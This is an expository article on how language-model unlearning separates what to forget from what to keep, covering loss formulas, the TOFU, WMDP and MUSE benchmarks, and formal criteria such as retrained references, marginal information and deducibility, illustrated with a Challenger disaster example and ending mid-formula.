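# Formal criteria for separating what to forget from what to keep in language model unlearning

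## Forget sets, retain sets and collateral damage

Machine unlearning means modifying a trained model so that it loses some of what it learned and keeps the rest. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work aimed to satisfy privacy law, particularly the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection rules. The list of things to remove has grown with large language models. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples copyrighted novels, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon.

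A developer might want a model to forget the Challenger disaster of January 1986, in which a space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its seven crew members died. The model should no longer be able to describe the accident or name the seal that failed. It should still be able to state that Challenger first flew in 1983 and that Sally Ride became the first American woman in space aboard it, and to explain how a solid rocket booster works. All these facts appear close together in the training text, and the model does not store each one as a separate entry that an engineer could delete.

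### How a model learns a document

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers written together as $\theta$, to lower the next-token loss. For a text of $n$ tokens this is

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

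The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, has one component per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its component, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, then repeats this on the next batch of text.

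Training on a news report about Challenger nudges a very large number of the model's parameters in this way. The model doesn't use the report after that, so deleting the file from the training data leaves every parameter unchanged. The developer also can't simply subtract the nudge afterwards, because all later updates started from parameters it had already shifted, and texts about Sally Ride, rubber and Florida weather have since changed the same parameters.

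The clean remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the report, and many studies use this retrained reference as their standard of comparison. For a large model, retraining usually costs too much. It may also achieve less than the developer hoped. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a retrained model can still predict some of the removed examples correctly because it generalises from the remaining data, which here includes thousands of other pages that mention Challenger.

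### Two sets, two losses

Practical methods therefore start from the finished model and train it a little further on a different objective, using two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as questions about the accident with their true answers. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as questions about earlier shuttle flights.

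The forget set and the retain set are samples of what a model should forget and what it should keep. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) requires a successful method to work on paraphrases of the forget prompts as well as on the prompts themselves, so the target is always wider than the forget set. The retain set is a far sparser sample, since nobody can list everything else that a language model knows.

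Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum,

$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $L_f$ is the forget loss averaged over the forget set and $L_r$ is the retain loss averaged over the retain set. Lower is better for both. The retain loss is typically the ordinary next-token loss. The forget loss is where most methods differ.

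Unlearning often also removes knowledge or abilities that the model should keep, which is called collateral damage. The weighted sum allows this, because a step that worsens $L_r$ still lowers the total if it improves $L_f$ by more than $\lambda$ times as much. $\lambda$ therefore sets the penalty for damage. The penalty covers only the retain set, so if no retain question concerns Sally Ride, forgetting her does not raise the objective.

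### The standard methods

Gradient ascent is the oldest unlearning method still commonly used as a baseline. It lowers the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to an unwanted answer $y$ after prompt $x$, by minimising the forget loss $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Researchers hoped that raising the usual training loss on the forget set in this way would roughly undo the earlier gradient descent.

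*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the failure of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the text to be forgotten, and because a log-probability has no lower limit, training can always push it further down. The paper shows that in a simple classifier, the gradient for an example stays roughly the same size after the example has been forgotten, so training keeps changing the parameters just as fast. In the paper's language-model experiments, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish.

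Gradient difference, introduced in 2022, adds the retain loss to gradient ascent so that each step also trains on material to keep, but the forget term remains unbounded.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, from April 2024, was negative preference optimization (NPO). They took a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half:

$$L_f(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

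Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value still has a weight of about 0.67. At $10^{-20}$ of the original value, which is not extreme for a long answer, the weight is about 0.02, so the loss barely lowers the probability further. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight approaches 1 and the gradient approaches that of gradient ascent.

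SimNPO followed in October 2024. Fan and colleagues objected that NPO measures progress by distance from the original model, which says little about how much forgetting an example still needs. An answer that the original model barely remembered gets pushed as far as one that it knew by heart. SimNPO drops $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and uses the average log-probability per token of the answer. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss in a form equivalent to

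$$L_f(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ a margin. In 2026 Boglioni and colleagues still treated SimNPO as the best of the gradient-based methods.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model. At each layer a language model turns its input into a long vector of numbers, its hidden representation. RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that its vectors for forget text move towards a fixed random target, while its vectors for retain text stay where they were:

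$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the representation in the model being trained, $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the one in the frozen original, $u$ is a random unit vector, and $c$ is a number that sets the length of the target. The first version of the method, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) named CUT in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had a less arbitrary target. They ran the model on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a dangerous subject, and pushed representations along the difference between the two results. RMU uses a random direction instead, and according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) it remains among the most widely used methods. Its retain term penalises changes in activations, not in predictions, so "keeping" here means something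 different from what it means in gradient difference.

### Three benchmarks from 2024

Most published measurements of unlearning come from three benchmarks released within seven months of one another. Each has its own definition of what a model should retain, and its results depend on that definition.

*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), came first. It used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and trained models on all of them. The task was to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because the authors were invented, the experimenters knew exactly where the models' knowledge of them came from. They tested what the models still knew at increasing distance from the target: the other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world.

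Their measure of survival, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three on each of those three sets. The three scores are the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a score based on the truth ratio, which compares the probability of false answers with that of a paraphrased true one. A single bad score can lower the harmonic mean sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

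In TOFU, using gradient difference to forget 5% of the invented authors sharply worsened answers about the other invented authors. Answers about real authors deteriorated less, and those about general facts hardly changed. This pattern is a large part of why researchers expect unlearning to do more damage to knowledge that is similar to what is being forgotten. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

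In March 2024, Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of several thousand four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. For biology, the forget set was a collection of research papers and the retain set was Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles. They used MMLU, a broad exam covering many academic subjects, to test what the model retained. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, their method cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

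The result looks worse when broken down by subject. Accuracy held up on college biology and college computer science but fell steeply on virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects nearest the target. Li and colleagues attributed this to the retain set, because Wikitext alone did not specify exactly what to keep. They had gathered retain sets specific to biology and computer security but did not use them because the method performed better when the retain text was unlike the forget text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which reports that a newer method outperforms RMU on WMDP, continues the convention of using Wikitext as the retain set, though it does examine the MMLU subjects close to the target.

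*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, July 2024) moved to real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, it put a fan encyclopaedia in the retain set. A method had to remove the books' wording and the answers to questions about them while keeping the encyclopaedia's content intact, which is close to the shuttle problem. *MUSE* scored six properties, including whether an outsider could detect that the model had seen the text and how well the method handled repeated removal requests.

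Before unlearning, the model in the news experiment scored 63.9 on questions about the forget articles and 55.2 on questions about the retain articles. Gradient ascent alone and NPO alone brought both scores to zero. NPO with an added retain loss scored 54.6 on the forget questions and 40.5 on the retain questions, compared with 33.1 and 55.0 for the retrained reference. So the weighted sum under-forgot and caused collateral damage in the same run, and no choice of $\lambda$ is guaranteed to prevent both problems.

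More recent papers often also report extraction strength. To compute it, an evaluator gives the model increasingly long prefixes of the true answer and notes the shortest one from which the model completes the rest correctly. If the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer are enough, the extraction strength is 0.75, the share of the answer that the model supplied. It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

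Such measures only cover a model's outputs. Boglioni and colleagues planted personal data about invented people in parameters they chose, then checked which parameters each unlearning method changed. In the smaller of their two models, SimNPO had some of the best forgetting scores for email addresses, but its changes barely distinguished the parameters holding the planted data from the others (0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

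### Signals and criteria

A benchmark detects damage only after it has happened, and only on the questions it contains. An unlearning method needs something to guide its updates while they are being computed. Two different things can provide this guidance, and researchers often conflate them.

A signal is a measurement that researchers expect to correlate with collateral damage, though they have not proved that it determines the damage. The developer in the shuttle case might compare the model's internal vectors for "Why did Challenger break apart?" and "Who flew on Challenger in June 1983?" and find them very similar. This similarity suggests that unlearning the first answer may damage the second. But the model may still answer the second question correctly and fail on a question with quite different vectors.

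A criterion is a precisely stated condition that a model or an update either meets or fails. For example, an update might be required to leave the loss unchanged on each of 100 listed retain questions, to the accuracy that gradients give for very small steps. Anyone with the model can check this. One can also try to prove that a method always meets the criterion, and a single counterexample refutes that claim. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for blaming side effects on entanglement, measured for instance by the similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent a text), without stating formally and testably what was to be disentangled.

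Putting a threshold on a signal does not turn it into a test for collateral damage. The rule "Reject any forget example whose similarity to the retain set exceeds 0.7" gives a yes-or-no result, but it checks only similarity, and inferring damage from similarity is still a guess.

A precise criterion, though, covers only what it mentions. The developer's 100 questions may all keep their loss while the model forgets Sally Ride, because none of the 100 was about her or because the actual step was too large for the gradient's prediction to hold. The WMDP experiment had the same weakness. Even a proof that its updates left the loss unchanged on every Wikitext passage in the retain set would not have covered the virology questions.

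## Defining the two sides by the training data

The oldest criterion for unlearning is that the model should end up as if it had never read the forget set. It should therefore lose what it learned only from the forget set and keep what it would have learned anyway. Because this criterion is defined by the training data, it needs no list of retain questions.

Three invented documents illustrate this in the Challenger case. An article in the *Herald* gives the cause of the accident, which was the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring, and quotes an eyewitness's remark that appears nowhere else. An article in the *Courier* also gives the cause, along with the temperature at the launch pad that morning, which no other document has. A biography of the physicist Richard Feynman never states the cause, but it mentions that he dipped a piece of an O-ring in ice water at a public hearing to demonstrate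 the fault in the part that had failed. The publisher of the *Herald* now asks the developer to remove its article.

### The retrained reference

A model retrained on everything except the *Herald* article can still name the O-ring, because the *Courier* is in its training data, but it cannot quote the eyewitness. Retraining gives a slightly different model each time, since training starts from random parameters and processes the documents in random order. The reference is therefore a probability distribution over models, which an unlearning method has to reproduce at least approximately.

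Neel and colleagues made this precise in 2021 with a definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take as the standard one. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A(D)$ for the random outcome of training on $D$, and $U$ for the random outcome of unlearning $S$ from that model. The method achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible parameter settings,

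$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U\in R]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[U\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small additional absolute difference. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and let $R$ contain all parameter settings with which the model completes the eyewitness's remark correctly. If 2% of retrained models do so by luck, between 0.9% and 3.2% of unlearned models must do so, and a method that makes the remark impossible fails. If $R$ instead contains the settings with which the model names the O-ring, and 95% of retrained models name it, at least 85% of unlearned models must name it too, so the same condition limits both under-forgetting and over-forgetting.

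How much a single example contributed is the difference between two such probabilities. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorization score from earlier work by Feldman, which for example $i$ with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The remark scores close to 1 and the O-ring close to 0. The same difference measured on another example $j$ is the cross-influence of $i$ on $j$. If memorization and cross-influence are both low for the whole forget set, a removal request should leave the model unchanged. If memorization is high and cross-influence is low, the model should lose only the forget examples. If both are high, it should also get worse on other examples.

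That last case conflicts with the usual idea of collateral damage. Suppose the *Herald* explained a technical term that the *Courier* used without explanation. A model retrained without the *Herald* would do worse on the *Courier* article, so an unlearned model that still did well on it would violate the criterion. An evaluator who scored the *Courier* article as part of the retain set would record this required drop in performance as damage.

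### Testing a model against the reference

Researchers cannot check the definition directly on a large language model, because they would have to retrain many models and compare distributions over billions of parameters. Instead, they compare the outputs of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model.

Maini and colleagues do this in TOFU with the truth ratio, which also enters their utility score. For a question $q$ with paraphrased true answer $\tilde a$ and five false answers $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$, it is

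$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}P(\hat a_k\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_k|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. A ratio of 0.25 means that the model finds the true answer four times as probable per token as a typical false one. They paraphrase the true answer because training on one exact wording inflates the probability of that wording.

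Each forget question yields one ratio from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each model's ratios that falls below a threshold, and finds the largest difference between the two shares across all thresholds. The p-value, which TOFU reports as "forget quality", is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near zero means that the models differ, which may be because the unlearned model still favours the true answers or because it avoids them more than a model that had never seen them would.

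*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.0, on the smallest TOFU task. It also found that on the two larger tasks, the rival methods' answers overlapped with the true ones much less than the retrained model's did, because most of the rival methods' answers were nonsense. The 0.99 is a p-value from a test on only 40 questions, and a high p-value on so few questions is compatible with quite different models. With 40 values on each side, the test detects a difference at the usual 5% level only if the largest gap exceeds about 0.30, whereas a gap of about 0.10 is enough with the 400 questions of the largest task.

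Membership inference is the other common test. An attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. After successful unlearning, the attack should do no better on the forget set than it does against the retrained model. Pushing the text's probability very low doesn't help, since an unusually low probability also suggests that the text was in the training data.

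Both tests need a retrained model for comparison, which an outside auditor rarely has. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, add that a dishonest developer who is allowed to use fresh randomness at every check could, in principle, produce outputs that pass without deleting anything. They also consider schemes that rely on training logs or recorded random seeds easy to fake. Maini and colleagues concede that earlier work showed auditing to be impossible in some settings, even with the full training record, and they present their own test as a heuristic.

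### Untraining and unlearning

The *Herald*'s publisher cares about one article, while a developer might give the same article to the same algorithm because they want the model not to know the accident's cause. Triantafillou and colleagues argued in 2026 that researchers had been using "unlearning" for both problems. They call removing the influence of the listed examples *untraining*, and reserve *unlearning* for removing the whole behaviour or concept that the examples illustrate.

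The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition describes untraining. The paper sketches another definition for unlearning in the narrow sense. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples that show a behaviour $B$, and let the forget set $S$ be a representative part of it. The unlearned model should be indistinguishable from $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model retrained without any of $S^{\text{full}}$, although the unlearning algorithm receives only $S$. The removal therefore has to generalise from $S$ to the rest of $S^{\text{full}}$, which the paper compares to the way a model trained on a finite sample has to generalise to the distribution behind it.

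The same forget set can require no change to the model under untraining but a large change under unlearning. Suppose the *Herald* article had contained only the cause of the accident, without the exclusive remark. The model would have learned the cause without that article, so untraining it means leaving the model unchanged. Unlearning the cause means matching a model trained on neither the *Herald* nor the *Courier* article, which takes a large change. Triantafillou and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model trained with differential privacy. Such training limits how much any single example can affect the model, so untraining one example requires no change, even if the model has fully learned the topic that someone wants it to unlearn.

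There is evidence that the difference between untraining and unlearning matters in practice. When Goel and colleagues tried in 2024 to remove the effects of corrupted training data, algorithms made for untraining failed catastrophically once the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also discuss a finding that, after gradient ascent or NPO, a model stops producing the exact text in the forget set but still produces paraphrases of it. This is a failure of unlearning, though it may be acceptable if the goal is untraining.

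Membership inference on the forget set is a reasonable test of untraining, but it cannot confirm unlearning. An attack may find no trace of the three reports that the developer listed and still detect thirty others on the same subject.

The weak point of the second definition is $S^{\text{full}}$, which the forget set alone does not determine. An article about an O-ring could illustrate the cause of the accident, the accident itself, the shuttle programme or the news of 1986. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, for which no natural set of training examples exists. In safety work, the forget examples may not have been in the training data. Documents also have more than one subject. Removing the *Courier* article because it contains the cause also removes the only record of the launch temperature, so the reference model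 lacks a fact nobody wanted to delete.

### Marginal information

The retrained reference identifies what the forget set alone contributed, but it requires retraining the model. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, turn a related idea into a training loss. They imagine a model trained on reports of the same event in *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, with permission to use only the *Post*. They would remove the *Times* article's phrasing, style and exclusive content, and keep the facts that the *Post* also reported. They object that gradient ascent and related methods suppress everything in the forget text and depend on the retain loss to restore the shared part.

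Their method measures how much the model's outputs shift when forget text joins the retain text. It runs the current model over the retain texts and averages the next-token distributions at each position $t$, which gives $p_t^r$. The forget texts give $p_t^u$ in the same way. Mixing the two in proportion to the number of texts gives

$$p_t^d=\alpha\,p_t^r+(1-\alpha)\,p_t^u,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of retain texts. Now imagine a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin $Z$, picks a position at random, and draws a token from $p_t^r$ or from $p_t^d$, depending on the coin. An observer sees the position and the token and has to guess how the coin fell. The marginal information is the mutual information between what the observer sees, $X$, and the coin:

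$$I(X;Z)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{JSD}(p_t^d,p_t^r),\qquad \text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\quad m=\tfrac{p+q}{2}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions and $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. The result is between 0 and 1 bit, and is 0 when the two distributions agree at every position. Forgetting-MarI minimises a weighted sum of this quantity and a second term that keeps the model's average outputs on retain text close to the original model's.

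The mutual information limits how well any observer can play the game. If $H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$, then

$$\text{accuracy}\le 1-H^{-1}\big(1-I(X;Z)\big),$$

where $H^{-1}$ returns the value between 0 and ½. The coin starts with one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the token removes $I$ bits on average. An observer who guesses wrong with probability $e$ can have at most $H(e)$ bits of uncertainty left, because $H$ is concave. So $H(e)\ge 1-I$, and the bound follows.

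Suppose the *Herald* article is the forget set and the *Courier* article is the retain set. At one position, both articles are about to name the failed part, and the model gives "O-ring" a probability of 0.9 in either context, so the divergence is zero. At another, the *Herald* has an unusual word from the eyewitness, which the model gives a probability of 0.9 after the *Herald*'s text and 0.1 after the *Courier*'s. The sets are equal in size, so the mixture gives the word 0.5, and if all other words count as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.147 bits. Averaged over both positions, the marginal information is 0.073 bits and the bound on accuracy is 66%. The best possible observer reaches 60%, with 50% at the O-ring and 70% at the unusual word. Training lowers the loss by bringing the model's two predictions for the unusual word closer together, and the loss creates no pressure to change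 the O-ring prediction.

All of this depends on the *Courier* being in the retain set. If the developer leaves it out, nothing in the retain text matches the *Herald*'s sentence about the cause, so the loss treats the O-ring detail as the *Herald*'s own contribution, even though retraining would still preserve it.

Averaging also discards important information. Suppose the forget set consists of "Michael Smith was a pilot" and "Christa McAuliffe was a teacher", and the retain set consists of "Robert Crippen was a pilot" and "Barbara Morgan was a teacher". At the last word, the model's average prediction is half "pilot" and half "teacher" for both sets, so the divergence at that position is zero, even though the model predicts the correct occupation for each person. For large, mixed collections, Xu and colleagues recommend a version that also averages over positions, which discards even more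 of the context that links a word to a fact.

There is a further gap between the loss and the retrained reference. A model that has never read the *Herald* will still respond differently to the *Herald*'s text and to a cookery book, so its own marginal information is above zero. Xu and Strohmer's companion paper has a theorem that makes the consequence visible. Let $\text{TV}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For outputs on the mixture of retain and forget text, and with a fair coin,

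$$\text{TV}(\text{unlearned},\text{retrained})\le\sqrt{\tfrac12}\left(\sqrt{\delta_u}+\sqrt{\delta_r}\right)+\sqrt{2\,I(X;Z)}+G.$$

Here $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ measure how far the unlearned and retrained models are from ideal predictions on retain data, $I(X;Z)$ is the marginal information of the unlearned model's outputs, and $G$ is the distance between the retrained model's outputs on retain text and on the mixture. Good performance and low marginal information shrink every term except $G$. When the forget text is unlike the retain text, $G$ may be large, and the theorem then allows the unlearned model to be far from the reference.

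Xu and colleagues also prove a bound aimed at membership inference. It compares the model's loss on a forget text, given the text's own preceding words, with its loss on the same tokens given the words of a retain text. The difference is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{g\,(1-\alpha)}\sqrt{I(X;Z)},$$

where $g$ is the lowest probability that any of the tokens receives in either context. With forget text making up a tenth of the total and $g=0.01$, the factor in front of the root is about 2,800. To guarantee a difference below 0.1, the marginal information would have to fall to roughly a billionth of a bit. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

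The experiments used two small models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, and two books, *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* and the 2025 memoir *Careless People*, which came out after the Llama model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a whole data set and then applied the unlearning methods. For the reference, they fine-tuned a fresh copy on only the retain part. This copy kept whatever it had learned about Harry Potter in its original training. Forgetting-MarI came close to the reference in next-token accuracy on the retain, forget and held-out text. A detector that uses token probabilities to infer whether a text was in the training data also gave nearly the same result for the unlearned model as for the reference.

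In another experiment, they removed three characters from GPT-2 one after another. The accuracies below are the percentages of next tokens the model predicted correctly after the last removal. Perplexity, measured on Wikipedia text, is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is spread across. DPO is the preference-training method that NPO is based on.

| Method | Retain text | Another Potter book | Hermione | Snape | Ron | Perplexity |
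|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting-MarI | 60.4 | 34.9 | 13.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 38.5 |
| Gradient difference | 78.2 | 31.7 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 61,550 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 49.3 | 28.9 | 9.6 | 14.7 | 7.1 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| DPO | 79.9 | 33.4 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 50.4 | 40.3 |

Forgetting-MarI is the only method here that made the model forget the characters and kept it usable, but it seems to have removed more than marginal information. A model that had never read the sentences about Hermione should predict them about as well as it predicts another book in the series (35%), but this one scored 13%. The results on *Careless People* look more plausible, at 34%, 30% and 28% on the three removed parts and 25% on held-out text. With gradient difference, the scores fell to between 4% and 12% on the removed parts and to 9% on the held-out text.

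### Facts that follow from other facts

Training data can imply a fact without stating it. The Feynman biography never gives the cause of the accident, but a reader can deduce it from two sentences. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines forgetting by whether a fact can still be deduced, without reference to retraining.

They represent what the model knows as a set $K$ of facts, each linking two things by a relation, and add a set $\mathcal R$ of logical rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K,\mathcal R)$ contains the facts in $K$ and everything that follows from them by repeated use of the rules. Suppose a method aimed at a target fact $k$ removes the set $U_k$. It has *deeply unlearned* $k$ if

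$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U_k,\mathcal R).$$

In their example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and the target can be deduced from these two facts using a rule about families. Deleting the target alone is therefore superficial unlearning. To succeed, the method also has to delete at least one of the other two facts.

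If the target has no other derivation, unlearning should delete only one of the two supporting facts. Wu and colleagues call a set of facts minimal if removing all of it blocks every derivation of the target, but removing only part of it does not. Either supporting fact in the example can be kept, but not both, so there are two minimal sets and the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is not unique.

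Two scores measure success. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removes, using the minimal set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. If a model knows 700 facts and a method removes the target and three unrelated facts, but neither the marriage nor the fatherhood, recall is 1/2 and accuracy is 695/698. Only a recall of exactly 1 meets the definition, because at any lower value the target still follows from the remaining facts. Finding the best minimal set is computationally hard in general, so Wu and colleagues generate a sample of minimal sets and use the best of those.

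The experiment used 100 invented people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, along with 48 rules. It fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts, then tested the removal of a single relationship, for 55 different targets. Some targets required the removal of more than ten facts. Gradient ascent could suppress a target alone without much loss, but none of the four methods tested reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, so removing one relationship meant losing almost a quarter of everything else. That recall threshold is lenient, and many targets can still be deduced when a method meets it.

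The methods were unlikely to succeed because they received only the target and no retain set. They could remove supporting facts only as a side effect, and the experiment measured whether those side effects happened to hit the right facts. Facts about family relationships were damaged more than those about birthplaces and jobs, so the damage was at least concentrated near the target.

A model also holds some facts with more confidence than others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) takes this into account when considering facts that support the one to be forgotten. For example, a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes confidence part of the criterion. It defines the strength of a chain of supporting facts as the model's confidence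 in the fact it is least sure of. Deep unlearning then requires both the model's confidence in the target and the strength of every supporting chain to fall below a chosen threshold.

Their method first searches for the chains by querying the model about people and things connected with the target. It also decodes names from the model's hidden representations that are missing from its answers. It then solves a minimum-cut problem to find the set of facts that breaks every chain and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. An ordinary unlearning algorithm then removes the target and the chosen facts. They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books with Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The results below are for NPO with a retain loss. "Chains broken" is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the supporting chains weakened, and "nearby facts" is the share of neighbouring facts for which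 the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke most chains with moderate side effects. It was much less effective on Gemma, perhaps partly because a cut blocks only the chains that the search has found. The search found 1,376 valid chains, while a reference graph built from the books gave 2,794. Effectiveness also fell as the number of targets grew, from an average of 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200 on Qwen.

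### The four criteria on one request

We can now apply all four criteria to the *Herald* article. The forget set is the article, and the fact the developer has in mind is that an O-ring failure caused the accident. The retain set includes the Feynman biography but not the *Courier* article, which is elsewhere in the training data.

| Criterion | Eyewitness's remark (*Herald*) | Launch temperature (*Courier*) | Cause of the accident | Feynman's demonstration (biography) |
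|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraining | lose | keep | keep | keep |
| Unlearning of the cause | lose | lose | keep only what a model could infer from the biography | keep |
| Marginal information | lose | not covered | lose | keep |
| Deducibility | keep | keep | lose | lose at least one of the two facts |

Untraining preserves the cause because the *Courier* article is still in the data. Marginal information removes it because the article is not in the retain set, and adding it there would reverse the result. Under the unlearning definition, the outcome depends on whether the biography counts as an example of "knowing the cause", which the definition doesn't specify. Deducibility is the only criterion that requires the model to lose something from the retain set, and the only one that allows it to keep the publisher's exclusive quotation.

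The same finished model can therefore pass or fail depending on the reference. A model that has lost only the remark and can still give the O-ring as the cause meets the publisher's request exactly, but not the goal of a developer who wanted the cause removed. If the model can no longer give the launch temperature, an evaluator using the untraining definition would count that as collateral damage, while one using the unlearning definition would count it as a match with the retrained reference.

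## Gradient similarity as a signal

All four criteria apply to a finished model. During unlearning, a developer needs a measurement fast enough to compute at every step. The most common choice is to compare the gradient of the forget loss, $g_f=\nabla_\theta L_f$, with the gradient of the retain loss, $g_r=\nabla_\theta L_r$, both of which most methods calculate anyway.

### The sign of the dot product

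Suppose the developer takes one step that lowers the forget loss and ignores the retain set, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta g_f$. If the step is small, the retain loss changes by

$$L_r(\theta-\eta g_f)-L_r(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_r\cdot g_f .$$

The dot product $g_r\cdot g_f$ multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the results. If it is negative, the right-hand side is positive and the step raises the retain loss. Researchers call this a gradient conflict. In the Challenger case, lowering one parameter might make the model less likely to name both the O-ring and Sally Ride. The two losses then slope in opposite directions along that parameter, which adds a negative term to the sum.

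Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives their cosine,

$$\cos(g_f,g_r)=\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_f\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert},$$

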